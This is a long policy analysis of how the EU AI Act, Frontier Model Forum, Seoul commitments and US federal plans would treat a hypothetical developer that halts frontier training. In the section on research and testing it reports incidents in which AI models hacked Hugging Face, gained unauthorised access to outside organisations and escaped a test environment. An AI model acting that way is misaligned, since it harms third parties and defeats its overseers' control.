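There is no official list, and the best substitute is a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training. It identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Many of the figures are rough because most developers don't publish their compute. Among the models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26 FLOP.

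The 33 models come from 12 developers. One is Inflection, which stopped competing at the frontier in 2024 after Microsoft hired most of its staff. Its two models, trained with almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, are still in the count.

Epoch's data end in mid-2025, so the current number is certainly higher. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. For California's threshold of 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects from about 10 models in a conservative scenario to 80 in an aggressive one at the start of 2027, and 61 to 528 by 2030. These projections include only notable, publicly known models with a training run of their own, so the full number above the threshold would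 be larger.

The counts rise this fast because the largest training runs keep growing, by a factor of 4.6 a year in Epoch's median scenario. At that rate, a threshold equal to the largest run today would be about a hundredth of the largest run in three years. The EU's threshold started at roughly half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. If Company A's run had been the largest at the time, the largest run about eighteen months later would be ten times its size. By then, Company A's model would be one of a hundred or more in a class meant for the most advanced models.

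### What training compute still predicts

Gains in training efficiency add to the problem created by growth in compute. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency triples every year. A developer that needed 10^26 FLOP to match Company A's model in 2028 would need less than 4 × 10^24 in 2031. The presumption would then cover Company A's model but not a newcomer's equally capable one.

Epoch's estimates show the effect on a small scale. When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch estimates it from the model's test scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is close enough to show that compute and capability are correlated, at least among models of similar efficiency. One of the larger errors was for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient Chinese model, which took 10^24 FLOP to train but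 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times as much.

Distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs, also weakens the link between training compute and ability. The larger model's training compute doesn't count towards the smaller model's total, although the compute used to generate private training data does. The smaller model can therefore have much of a frontier model's ability and stay well under 10^25 FLOP. If Company A distilled its own model, the result might not count as a separate model, because the Commission treats whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run (the main run on broad data, before any fine-tuning) as part of one model.

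A model can also give better answers by using more compute when it responds. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before replying, which adds nothing to their training compute. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from test scores. Even under halt 2, with all training stopped, Company A could give its model more time per question and better tools, and sell a stronger product with the same training FLOP total.

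The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) concludes that compute thresholds depart from the principle of technological neutrality and may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. That seems to describe where things are heading, but it doesn't follow that the EU should drop the threshold. A company knows how much compute it will use to train a model before the model exists and its capabilities can be tested, so regulators can start talking to the company while it is still planning the run. Compute is also easy to estimate. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy but uses it anyway, partly because a single number captures both the size of a model and the amount of its training data.

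Compute is a sensible basis for deciding which models to examine first, since some mistakes are acceptable at that stage if someone corrects them later. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that used little compute, and a provider can contest the classification of a harmless one that used a lot. These corrections work tolerably well for new models. But once a model has been on sale for three years, regulators have test scores, incident reports and user numbers, which are all better evidence of its risk than compute is, so compute is a poor basis for deciding when to stop examining it.

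### Company A at three thresholds

If the Commission does move the number, the size of the change will decide what happens to Company A.

| Threshold | Does the Act presume that Company A's model (3 × 10^26 FLOP) has high-impact capabilities? |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (current) | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP | Yes |
| 10^27 FLOP | No |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match California's and remove most of the models on Epoch's list, but not Company A's. At 10^27, the presumption would no longer apply to Company A's model. Fine-tuning would be unlikely to change that, since the company would have to use another 7 × 10^26 FLOP on the model, more than twice the compute of the original run. The Commission could still designate the model if, for example, a large number of European businesses kept using it.

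Company A would then be an ordinary provider. It would still have to keep technical documentation, give information about its model to the businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It would no longer have to evaluate the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, or meet the Act's cybersecurity standard.

Until that happens, the shrinking company keeps all its duties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Company A in 2030, the 3% would come to $9 million, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. California's civil penalty, by contrast, would no longer apply to the company that year.

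Improving the old model under halt 1 would not restart the process, because the Commission would count each upgrade as the same model, even if it were sold under a new name. Each upgrade would require new documentation and another review of the risks, but no new classification. Halts 1 and 2 differ under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that most of the relevant providers have signed and that the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Signatories send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but can skip the update for a model that hasn't changed. Company A would have to send regular updates if it kept fine-tuning, but could often skip them if it stopped.

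A halted company might instead switch to a rival's model with downloadable weights. It would become the provider of the modified version only if it changed the model significantly, which the Commission takes to mean that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a rival model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

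A company that halted training some time ago may have duties under the Act that are not yet due. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and stopping training before then does not change that deadline.

### Withdrawing the model from the market

Under halt 3, Company A would stop selling its model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Company A would be doing voluntarily what the Commission can request when a model is too risky, but the company's duties would not necessarily end.

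Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Company A did that in January 2027 and can't undo it. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission reads as starting with the large pre-training run and including development, market availability and use. The Commission gives no end date. If Company A's engineers still use the model every day, the lifecycle has presumably not ended. However, the measures only have to be proportionate to the risk, and a model with no customers presents much less risk.

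The Code of Practice is more definite about security. Signatories commit to protecting a model's weights until they securely delete them or release them for anyone to download. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A company's ageing model will probably become exempt eventually, but that depends entirely on what other developers release.

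The rules on internal use matter most for models that were never on sale. The European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A recital to the Act exempts purely internal processes that do neither, but the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope. A developer that halted training before releasing its best model could still become that model's provider under the Act if it then ran its European business on it.

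### The dispute over research and testing

The Act's first big enforcement dispute is about how far it covers what a developer does internally. It concerns the Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's models and another incident in the summer of 2026, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

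The Act's treatment of research may give the companies a good defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition in Article 3(63) and the rule on scope in Article 2(8) both exclude research and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the disagreement, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both positions. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is a stretch to say an agent that escapes a test environment has been put into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the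 Act during testing, but considered it enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers.

Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and nobody supplied anything to Hugging Face. But the Commission has other arguments. Providers must notify it of a large model before training is complete, so some duties begin before a model is on the market. And if a model under test came from the same pre-training run as one already on sale, the Commission would consider them the same model, which was therefore already on the market. Whether the models in these cases shared a pre-training run depends on technical details that the companies may not have published.

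The Commission may be preparing a different argument, that the incidents were a failure to assess risks during internal research. Bloomberg's sources think they could count as one and expect formal proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

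The outcome matters for a newcomer that abandons its first large run, as in halt 4. It would have notified the Commission before starting, because it planned to pass 10^25 FLOP, and would be left with an unfinished model that it had never supplied to anyone. On Scannell's reading the Act doesn't apply to that model, while on the official's reading it would apply only if the model got out and did damage in Europe.

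Company A's position under halt 3 is different, because the exclusions for research and development cover only the time before a model reaches the market, and its model has already been on the market. Article 2(6) doesn't apply either, since the company built the model to sell. If Company A withdrew the model but kept it for research in Europe, and the model escaped during a test, the company would have a weaker defence than a competitor whose newest model, from a new pre-training run, escaped before release.

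## The Frontier Model Forum: a test of rank and a test of capacity

The Frontier Model Forum judges whether a model is a frontier model by comparing it with other models. If a rival brought out a better model in March 2027, Company A's model would stop being a frontier model in March 2028, while California and the EU would still classify it as they did when it was released. To be a member of the Forum, a company has to show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models, and it keeps those for a while after it stops training. The Forum has published no rule on when a member must leave.

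### The twelve-month definition

To count as frontier for membership, a general-purpose model must outperform every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use conventional benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) or assessments of high-risk capabilities such as hacking.

The Forum's 2023 launch definition required a model to exceed the most advanced existing models, however new those were. Under the present definition, the fifth-best model in the world can still qualify, provided the four better ones have all been widely deployed for less than a year. The Forum says it deliberately extended the definition beyond the current state of the art to include more organisations able to contribute to its work. That reason mainly concerns companies close behind the leaders, but the one-year allowance helps a former leader that has halted training just as much.

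Suppose a rival widely deploys a better model than Company A's in March 2027, two months after Company A's release. For the next 12 months the rival's model is too new to count in the comparison, so Company A's model remains a frontier model. In March 2028 the rival's model starts to count, and Company A's model no longer qualifies because it doesn't outperform the rival's. Company A's model would have lost that status in the same month even if the company hadn't halted training on 1 July 2027, but the company would probably have had a newer model by then.

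Only the first better model matters, so the date is easy to work out for other cases.

| First better rival model in wide deployment | Company A's model stops qualifying | Time since the halt |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | February 2028 | 7 months |
| March 2027 | March 2028 | 8 months |
| September 2027 | September 2028 | 14 months |
| Never | Never | – |

The early dates are more realistic at the current pace of releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, has reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon dated 17 and 18 November 2026. Even so, a model that leads at its release always gets about a year, so Company A has until at least January 2028.

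Company A could postpone the date under halt 1 by continuing to fine-tune its model. An upgraded version released in March 2028 would have to outperform the rival's model from March 2027, but not anything released since, so the company could trail its competitors by almost a year and still have a frontier model. Halt 2 rules out such upgrades. The company could still give its model better tools or more computation per answer, but the definition leaves unclear whether such improvements count towards a model's performance.

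If every developer halted training at once, only a model that outperformed all the others would still meet the definition a year after the last release. The industry might then have a single frontier model, or none if the best two were tied.

### What the definition leaves open

Ties are possible. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum executive director's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that three leading models from the start of 2026, Gemini 3.1, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. The Forum hasn't specified how large a lead counts as outperforming, or whether a model must lead on every benchmark, on most of them, or on average. The "or" in the definition also seems to allow a model to qualify on high-risk capabilities alone. Company A's model could fall behind in coding and general knowledge but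 remain a frontier model because it was still the best at biology, for example.

Some tests are becoming too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark, and Meserole warned that many public cyber benchmarks were close to the point where their scores barely measure improvements. Suppose Company A's model and a rival's both got full marks on such a test. Once the rival's model had been widely deployed for a year, Company A's model would fail the comparison on that test because the two were tied.

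Not every test of dangerous behaviour measures capability. Gray Swan runs 17 benchmarks, and its chemical and biological misuse tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold against attack. A very capable model with strong safeguards would give attackers little help on these tests, so the results can't show which of two models has more knowledge of weapons.

The phrase "widely deployed" applies to the models used for comparison, not to the model being assessed. Company A's model would therefore remain a frontier model until March 2028 even under halt 3, in which the company takes it off the market. A rival's better model doesn't start the twelve months while the rival uses it only internally. The same is probably true of a model that only selected customers can use. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes that give trusted security specialists access to advanced cyber capabilities, and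 a model available only through one of these programmes would be hard to describe as widely deployed. If the best models are increasingly restricted in this way, a halted company's model will keep its frontier status longer than it would if the comparison included them.

Developers also retire models, which could affect Company A's deadline. If the rival replaced its March 2027 model with a successor in December 2027, the March model would have been available for only nine months. Under a literal reading of the definition, it wouldn't count, and the 12 months would start from the successor's release, giving Company A until December 2028. It is more sensible to count a model once 12 months have passed since it became widely available, even if it has since been retired, but the wording doesn't require that reading.

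### Expertise and resources

Company A would have had trouble meeting the Forum's launch criterion, "develop and deploy", from the day it halted training, since it would no longer be developing frontier models. The Forum now requires only evidence of the "expertise and resources to develop or deploy at scale" such models. A company can meet this requirement without training anything, and because of the "or", the ability to deploy is enough.

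On 2 July 2027, the day after it halts training, Company A has the same engineers, chips and bank balance as it had before the halt. It could start a new run, and it still serves a frontier model to customers at scale, so on any natural reading it meets the criterion.

The criterion gets harder to meet over time because what counts as a frontier model keeps changing. Suppose that Company A's run was the largest in January 2027 and that the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario. By January 2029 the largest run would take about 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The 100,000 chips that trained Company A's model in about 70 days would need four years to complete it. The Forum's definition is more lenient, because a model finished in January 2029 has to beat only the models of January 2028. Matching their compute would still take the old chips almost 11 months, and by then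 Company A's model would have to beat models trained with nearly four times as much compute as those. More efficient algorithms would shorten these times, but only if Company A's researchers had kept up with them.

People who want to train frontier models are likely to leave a company that has stopped, and Company A's falling revenue makes it harder to keep both staff and chips. Halt 3 is worse in this respect because it ends the model's revenue at once. A lab inside a large, profitable group could keep meeting the criterion for many years, since the group could pay to resume training whenever it wanted.

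A company that halts training would probably be able to deploy frontier models for longer than it could develop them. If it still ran data centres and a large customer business, it could offer a frontier model licensed from another company, since the criterion doesn't require the model to be its own. If Company A kept its chips for serving customers, it could have a decent claim to membership well after it could no longer train a competitive model.

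### The safety record and the right to delay

Members must also have a track record of safety. They must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must also show that they support safety research, including third-party evaluations. Halting training does not erase this record, although supporting research costs money. By February 2026, all six members had published a frontier AI framework that covers advanced cyber threats, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). SB 53 requires Company A to have a framework until the end of 2029 anyway.

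One safety condition, which comes close to addressing a halt, requires members to have processes for assessing a model's safety throughout its lifecycle and to show that these processes "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". It would be awkward for the Forum to require that members be able to hold back a model and then expel one for stopping on safety grounds. Company A could reasonably make that argument if its halt had followed from its own safety process.

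This protection is weak, though, because the condition covers deployment, and a company can hold back one model while it trains the next. Individual members may go further. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* makes both developing and deploying a model conditional on safeguards if tests indicate that the model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic threat. A member that halted training under such a framework would be following its ordinary safety process, but the Forum's criterion doesn't require members to be willing to stop training. It also doesn't guarantee that a member that stops will keep its place, and it can't help a company that has lost its expertise and resources since stopping.

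The last criterion is a commitment to take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and to help fund its safety efforts, for at least three years. If Company A joined when it released its model in January 2027, its commitment would run until at least January 2030, two and a half years after the halt. The promise is the company's, so it doesn't guarantee membership for that time, but it suggests that the Forum expects members to stay through changes in their business.

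The fees shouldn't be a problem even for a shrinking company. The Forum took $2 million in membership dues in the year to June 2024, according to its tax return, reproduced in the non-profit database Siviq. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the following year. The Forum had four members for most of the first year and six in the second, so both figures are consistent with a fee of about $500,000 per member, though the Forum hasn't published its fee. That would be one six-hundredth of Company A's revenue in 2029.

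### Who belongs and who doesn't

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole named the same six in June 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page records no new member since Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024. In November 2026 the Forum released a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes statements from every member except Meta, but there is no sign that Meta has left. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that those three members are also planning a separate body.

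Membership doesn't seem to follow the rankings closely. The three leading models in Meserole's coding example came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models, from the same three companies and xAI, for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had no model in either group. Their best models may still have passed the twelve-month test, which neither comparison applied. But all three companies clearly have the staff, chips and money to develop or deploy frontier models, which probably explains their membership better than the rank of any one model. This is encouraging for a company that has halted training but kept its resources.

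xAI is the clearest case of a company that has the capability but isn't a member. Its Grok 4.5 was the fourth model in FAR.AI's test. It has also published and updated a safety framework, as have Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). On openness it does much worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score, against an average of 40, while the five Forum members it assessed came in the middle. The index covers matters such as training data and compute, so a low score doesn't show that xAI would fail the Forum's safety criteria. There appears to be no public record of whether xAI has applied.

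A safety policy without the capability doesn't seem to be enough for membership either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such policies, including Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere, which don't belong to the Forum. Mistral, the best-known French developer, isn't a member either. Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies like these would fail the capability test or haven't wanted to join.

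The Chinese developers' absence probably has little to do with capability. A model can trail the leaders by several months and still pass the twelve-month test, so the best Chinese models might well qualify. But the Forum's members share sensitive information about threats and vulnerabilities under a March 2025 agreement, and Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could speed up their AI development by distilling American models without permission. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Admitting a Chinese developer would make that legal question much harder, and the current members might not want one even if it met every criterion.

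### How a member might leave

The Frontier Model Forum's public documents contain no rule for reviewing a member's eligibility, no date or event that ends a membership, and no procedure for expelling a member. It isn't clear whether the membership criteria apply after a company has joined. The Forum says they describe the members it seeks "to admit", and its tax return mentions an application process for new members, both of which suggest a test at entry. But the criteria state what "member firms must" do, which reads more like a continuing condition.

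The Forum may have a membership rule that outsiders can't see. It is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a corporation of this kind set its conditions of membership in its certificate of incorporation or bylaws. The Forum's bylaws don't appear to be public. In the section of its tax return on public access to governing documents, the Forum wrote that it had spent its first year developing those documents and had added information on eligibility and governance to its website.

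No member has ever left the Forum or halted training, so past practice gives little guidance on how the Forum would treat a member that halted. Membership evidently doesn't end automatically after the minimum term, since all four founders had been members for three years by July 2026 and all four contributed statements to the November release.

Without a known rule, the other members, whose representatives make up the board, would presumably decide. They are Company A's competitors, and some might object to sharing threat information with a company that no longer trains models. But they would have a practical reason to keep Company A as a member. Attackers often try the same jailbreak on several companies' models, and Company A would keep seeing attacks as long as customers used its product.

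## The Seoul commitments: companies named on a list

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, apply to companies by name. Sixteen companies agreed to them at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, four more joined in February 2025, and the UK government keeps the list. A company that halts training stays on the list because there is no known procedure for removing it. But the commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines by comparison with the most advanced models, so a company that has halted training can remain a signatory for years with almost nothing left to do under them.

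### What the signatories promised

The UK and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the summit. They are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight numbered paragraphs, which fall under three headings:

- Managing risk (I to V): assess the risks of frontier models throughout their lifecycle, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how to keep risks below them, decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one, and keep investing in the ability to do all this.
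- Accountability (VI): assign roles and enough resources to the work.
- Transparency (VII and VIII): publish how the company is carrying out its promises, share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as its home government, and explain what part outsiders play.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

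The text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all references to models and systems in the commitments mean frontier ones. This test is relative and lacks the one-year grace period that the Frontier Model Forum allows. If a rival released a better model in March 2027, Company A's model could stop being frontier AI that same month, well before the company halted. The plural "models" gives some leeway because it suggests a leading group rather than a single best model, but the group's size is undefined.

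Since the definition covers systems as well as models, Company A might keep up for longer by giving its old model better tools, even under halt 2, which rules out fine-tuning. But the definition, read literally, also includes unreleased models in the comparison, so a rival's unreleased model could push Company A's out of the category without anyone outside the rival knowing.

### The companies on the list

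The table lists all 20 signatories and what each had published by December 2025 according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Safety framework | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics | – |
| None | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

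It is hard to establish how a company got onto the list. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), its press release on the day, says the UK and South Korea "secured" the commitments. It calls the 16 companies the most significant in AI and emphasizes their geographical spread, but gives no criteria for choosing them. The four later names appeared in an update to a government document on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) asked the UK technology ministry for comment and got no reply. It is not public whether the newcomers applied or the government approached them.

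The Seoul list was put together for significance and geographical reach, so it was likely to include companies without a frontier model. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, is the clearest example. It joined the commitments and then published a safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), which states that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. The framework's definition is stricter than the Seoul one, since a model has to exceed the most advanced existing models, not just match them. Samsung's related document is about AI that runs on its devices, which cannot hold the largest models.

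The list also leaves out companies that arguably belong on it. In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Beijing startup 01.AI, predicted that China's AI sector would consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025). The Seoul list includes 01.AI but none of those three. This may be partly because Chinese industry had its own version by then. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found strong similarities between the Seoul text and Chinese commitments from December 2024.

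### Inflection AI

Inflection AI, a Californian startup with a chatbot called Pi, signed two months after losing the people who had built its models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March 2024 | Inflection releases its model Inflection-2.5 |
| 19 March 2024 | Microsoft announces that it has hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and other staff; Sean White becomes Inflection's chief executive |
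| 20 May 2024 | Inflection announces a new management team |
| 21 May 2024 | The UK and South Korea name Inflection as a signatory |
| 26 August 2024 | Inflection announces a cap on free use of Pi while it builds a business for corporate customers |
| 7 February 2025 | The UK government adds four companies to the list and records no removals |

Most of these dates come from *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a merger decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. The authority understood that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team. It reasoned that staff are the core of any business developing foundation models, because the technology quickly goes out of date without them, and concluded that Microsoft had "substantively acquired" Inflection's ability to develop foundation models and chatbots. Five months later, another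 British public body updated the list and left Inflection on it.

Inflection still had a model, since it kept ownership of its technology and gave Microsoft only a non-exclusive licence. Inflection claimed that Inflection-2.5 approached GPT-4's performance with 40% of the training compute. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) wrote that, if this held up, the model was in the same class as GPT-4 and three other rivals. Although Inflection didn't claim to match GPT-4, in May 2024 it could arguably say that it had a model at or near the frontier, but it lacked the team to make the next one.

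Reid Hoffman, the co-founder who stayed on the board, spoke for Inflection in the UK press release. He said he looked forward to discussing the company's safety framework at the summit in France. Nearly two years later, METR's index still included no framework from Inflection.

In the meantime, White had announced in *Redefining the Future of AI* that Inflection would concentrate on developers and businesses. Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) describes the company as focusing on more practical work and "less on chasing superintelligence". Its listing did not change, but this is little evidence of approval, since there is no sign that anyone reviewed it.

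### 01.AI

The startup 01.AI joined the list a month after its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that it would leave the largest models to others. In an interview on 7 January 2025, published in English as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot* (2025), Lee said that only tech giants could afford to train such models, and that future training at 01.AI would not exceed the scale of Yi-Lightning, its 2024 model. Alibaba had made offers to staff from the pre-training team in late December, and some had moved to a joint laboratory that Alibaba led. Lee denied rumours that he had sold the team.

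01.AI's decision to end very large training runs but continue work on smaller models is close to halt 1, though its reasons were commercial. The UK government added the company to the list on 7 February, which shows that a public retreat from large-scale training did not prevent it from being listed. The order of events doesn't prove that the government knew about the decision and thought it irrelevant, because 01.AI may have agreed to the commitments before it changed course.

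Like White at Inflection, Lee turned to corporate customers. The Decoder reports that 01.AI, with 200 employees, planned to focus on adapting DeepSeek's models for finance, gaming and legal clients. A signatory was building its business on models from a company that had not signed. As of June 2026, the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), recorded no change to the list since the day 01.AI joined.

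### Halting as a way of keeping the promise

Paragraph IV is unusual among the rules on frontier developers because it can require a company to stop. A signatory sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from trusted bodies such as its home government. It tests whether a model has reached those thresholds and applies safeguards. It may develop and deploy the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards can keep the risk that low, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

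A developer that halts on these grounds is doing what it promised. In the UK government's press release, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the clause as a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until their developers can make them safe.

The clause applies to one model at a time, however, so Company A could satisfy it by abandoning a dangerous run and starting a safer one. Ending all frontier training goes further than the text requires, unless the company concludes that any model it could build at frontier scale would cross its thresholds.

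A company that stops training for lack of money doesn't break its commitments either, because none of the numbered paragraphs obliges a signatory to train anything. In the introduction, the companies affirm a list of best practices that includes developing and deploying frontier AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. This is a general aspiration. On a very literal reading, a halted company neglects it, but it would be perverse to let it override a specific promise not to build something dangerous.

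Few signatories have turned paragraph IV into a full policy of their own. In its December 2025 comparison of the 12 published frameworks, METR found conditions for halting development in eight and for halting deployment in nine. Six companies had both: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and Nvidia had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither. Any of the six with both could therefore halt development under its own published rule, while xAI would have to rely on the Seoul text alone.

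### What is left for a company with no new model

Most of the promises still apply after the halt, as long as Company A's model counts as frontier AI. The company has to keep assessing the model's risks, which can change even if the model doesn't, for instance when users connect it to new tools. It has to protect weights it hasn't released. It also has to keep investing in risk assessment and safeguards, which is probably the hardest promise to keep for a company with shrinking revenue. Only the parts about training, such as assessing risks before and during a run, no longer apply.

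Once newer models have clearly overtaken Company A's, the company remains a signatory, but the commitments no longer apply to it because it has no frontier model. This could happen while its model has millions of users and California still requires the company to report serious incidents.

Signatories that never published a framework could use the same reasoning as an excuse. Inflection and 01.AI could say that the promise applied to frontier models and that they have none. Mistral or Zhipu could say the same whenever its best model trailed the leaders. Nvidia published a framework anyway, which counts against the excuse, but the wording of the commitments supports it. A relative definition works badly here because it lets every company outside the leading group decide that it currently has no obligations.

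### Leaving the list

The Seoul text has no procedure for withdrawing, no grounds for removal and no expiry date. The closest provision allows companies' approaches to evolve and commits them to explaining the changes and their reasons publicly. A company that halted training could use this provision to announce that it was cutting back its safety framework. Because the commitments are voluntary, it could presumably also announce that it was leaving, but the UK government would have to remove its name from the published list. It is unclear whether South Korea, which announced the commitments jointly with the UK, would have a say.

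Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the original 16 names on the list, and its successor added the other four. So officials have revised the list at least once, and they removed no names that time.

### The New Delhi commitments

The companies' next set of summit promises was the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements. Under the first commitment, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, participants will help produce evidence for policymakers about how people use AI. The second is about testing how well models work in different languages and settings. Neither pledge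 includes thresholds for severe risk or a promise to halt. This fits the wider shift that Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) observed, from AI safety as the organising theme towards adoption and development.

The announcement of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments doesn't seem to have included a test for which companies or models are at the frontier. Participants are again identified by name. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that leading frontier companies joined alongside Indian developers, including Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. None of these four developers is on the Seoul list, so being on it evidently wasn't a condition for joining.

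Company A could easily keep both New Delhi pledges after halt 1 or 2. It would have years of data on how customers used its model, and it could test that model in Hindi or Tamil without training another. Under halt 3 it would have no customers, and so no current use to study.

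## US federal plans: frontier status decided by testers or regulators

No US federal statute defines a frontier developer. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as frontier, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Several later plans would also have a regulator or an industry body select models by testing them. Companies deal with the testers mainly when they have a new model to release. Company A has no new model after its halt, so its old one could keep a frontier label for years with little effect.

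### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about cybersecurity. Agencies have to harden their own systems and set up a clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, to find and patch software flaws. Section 3 introduces the term "covered frontier model". It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model is covered.

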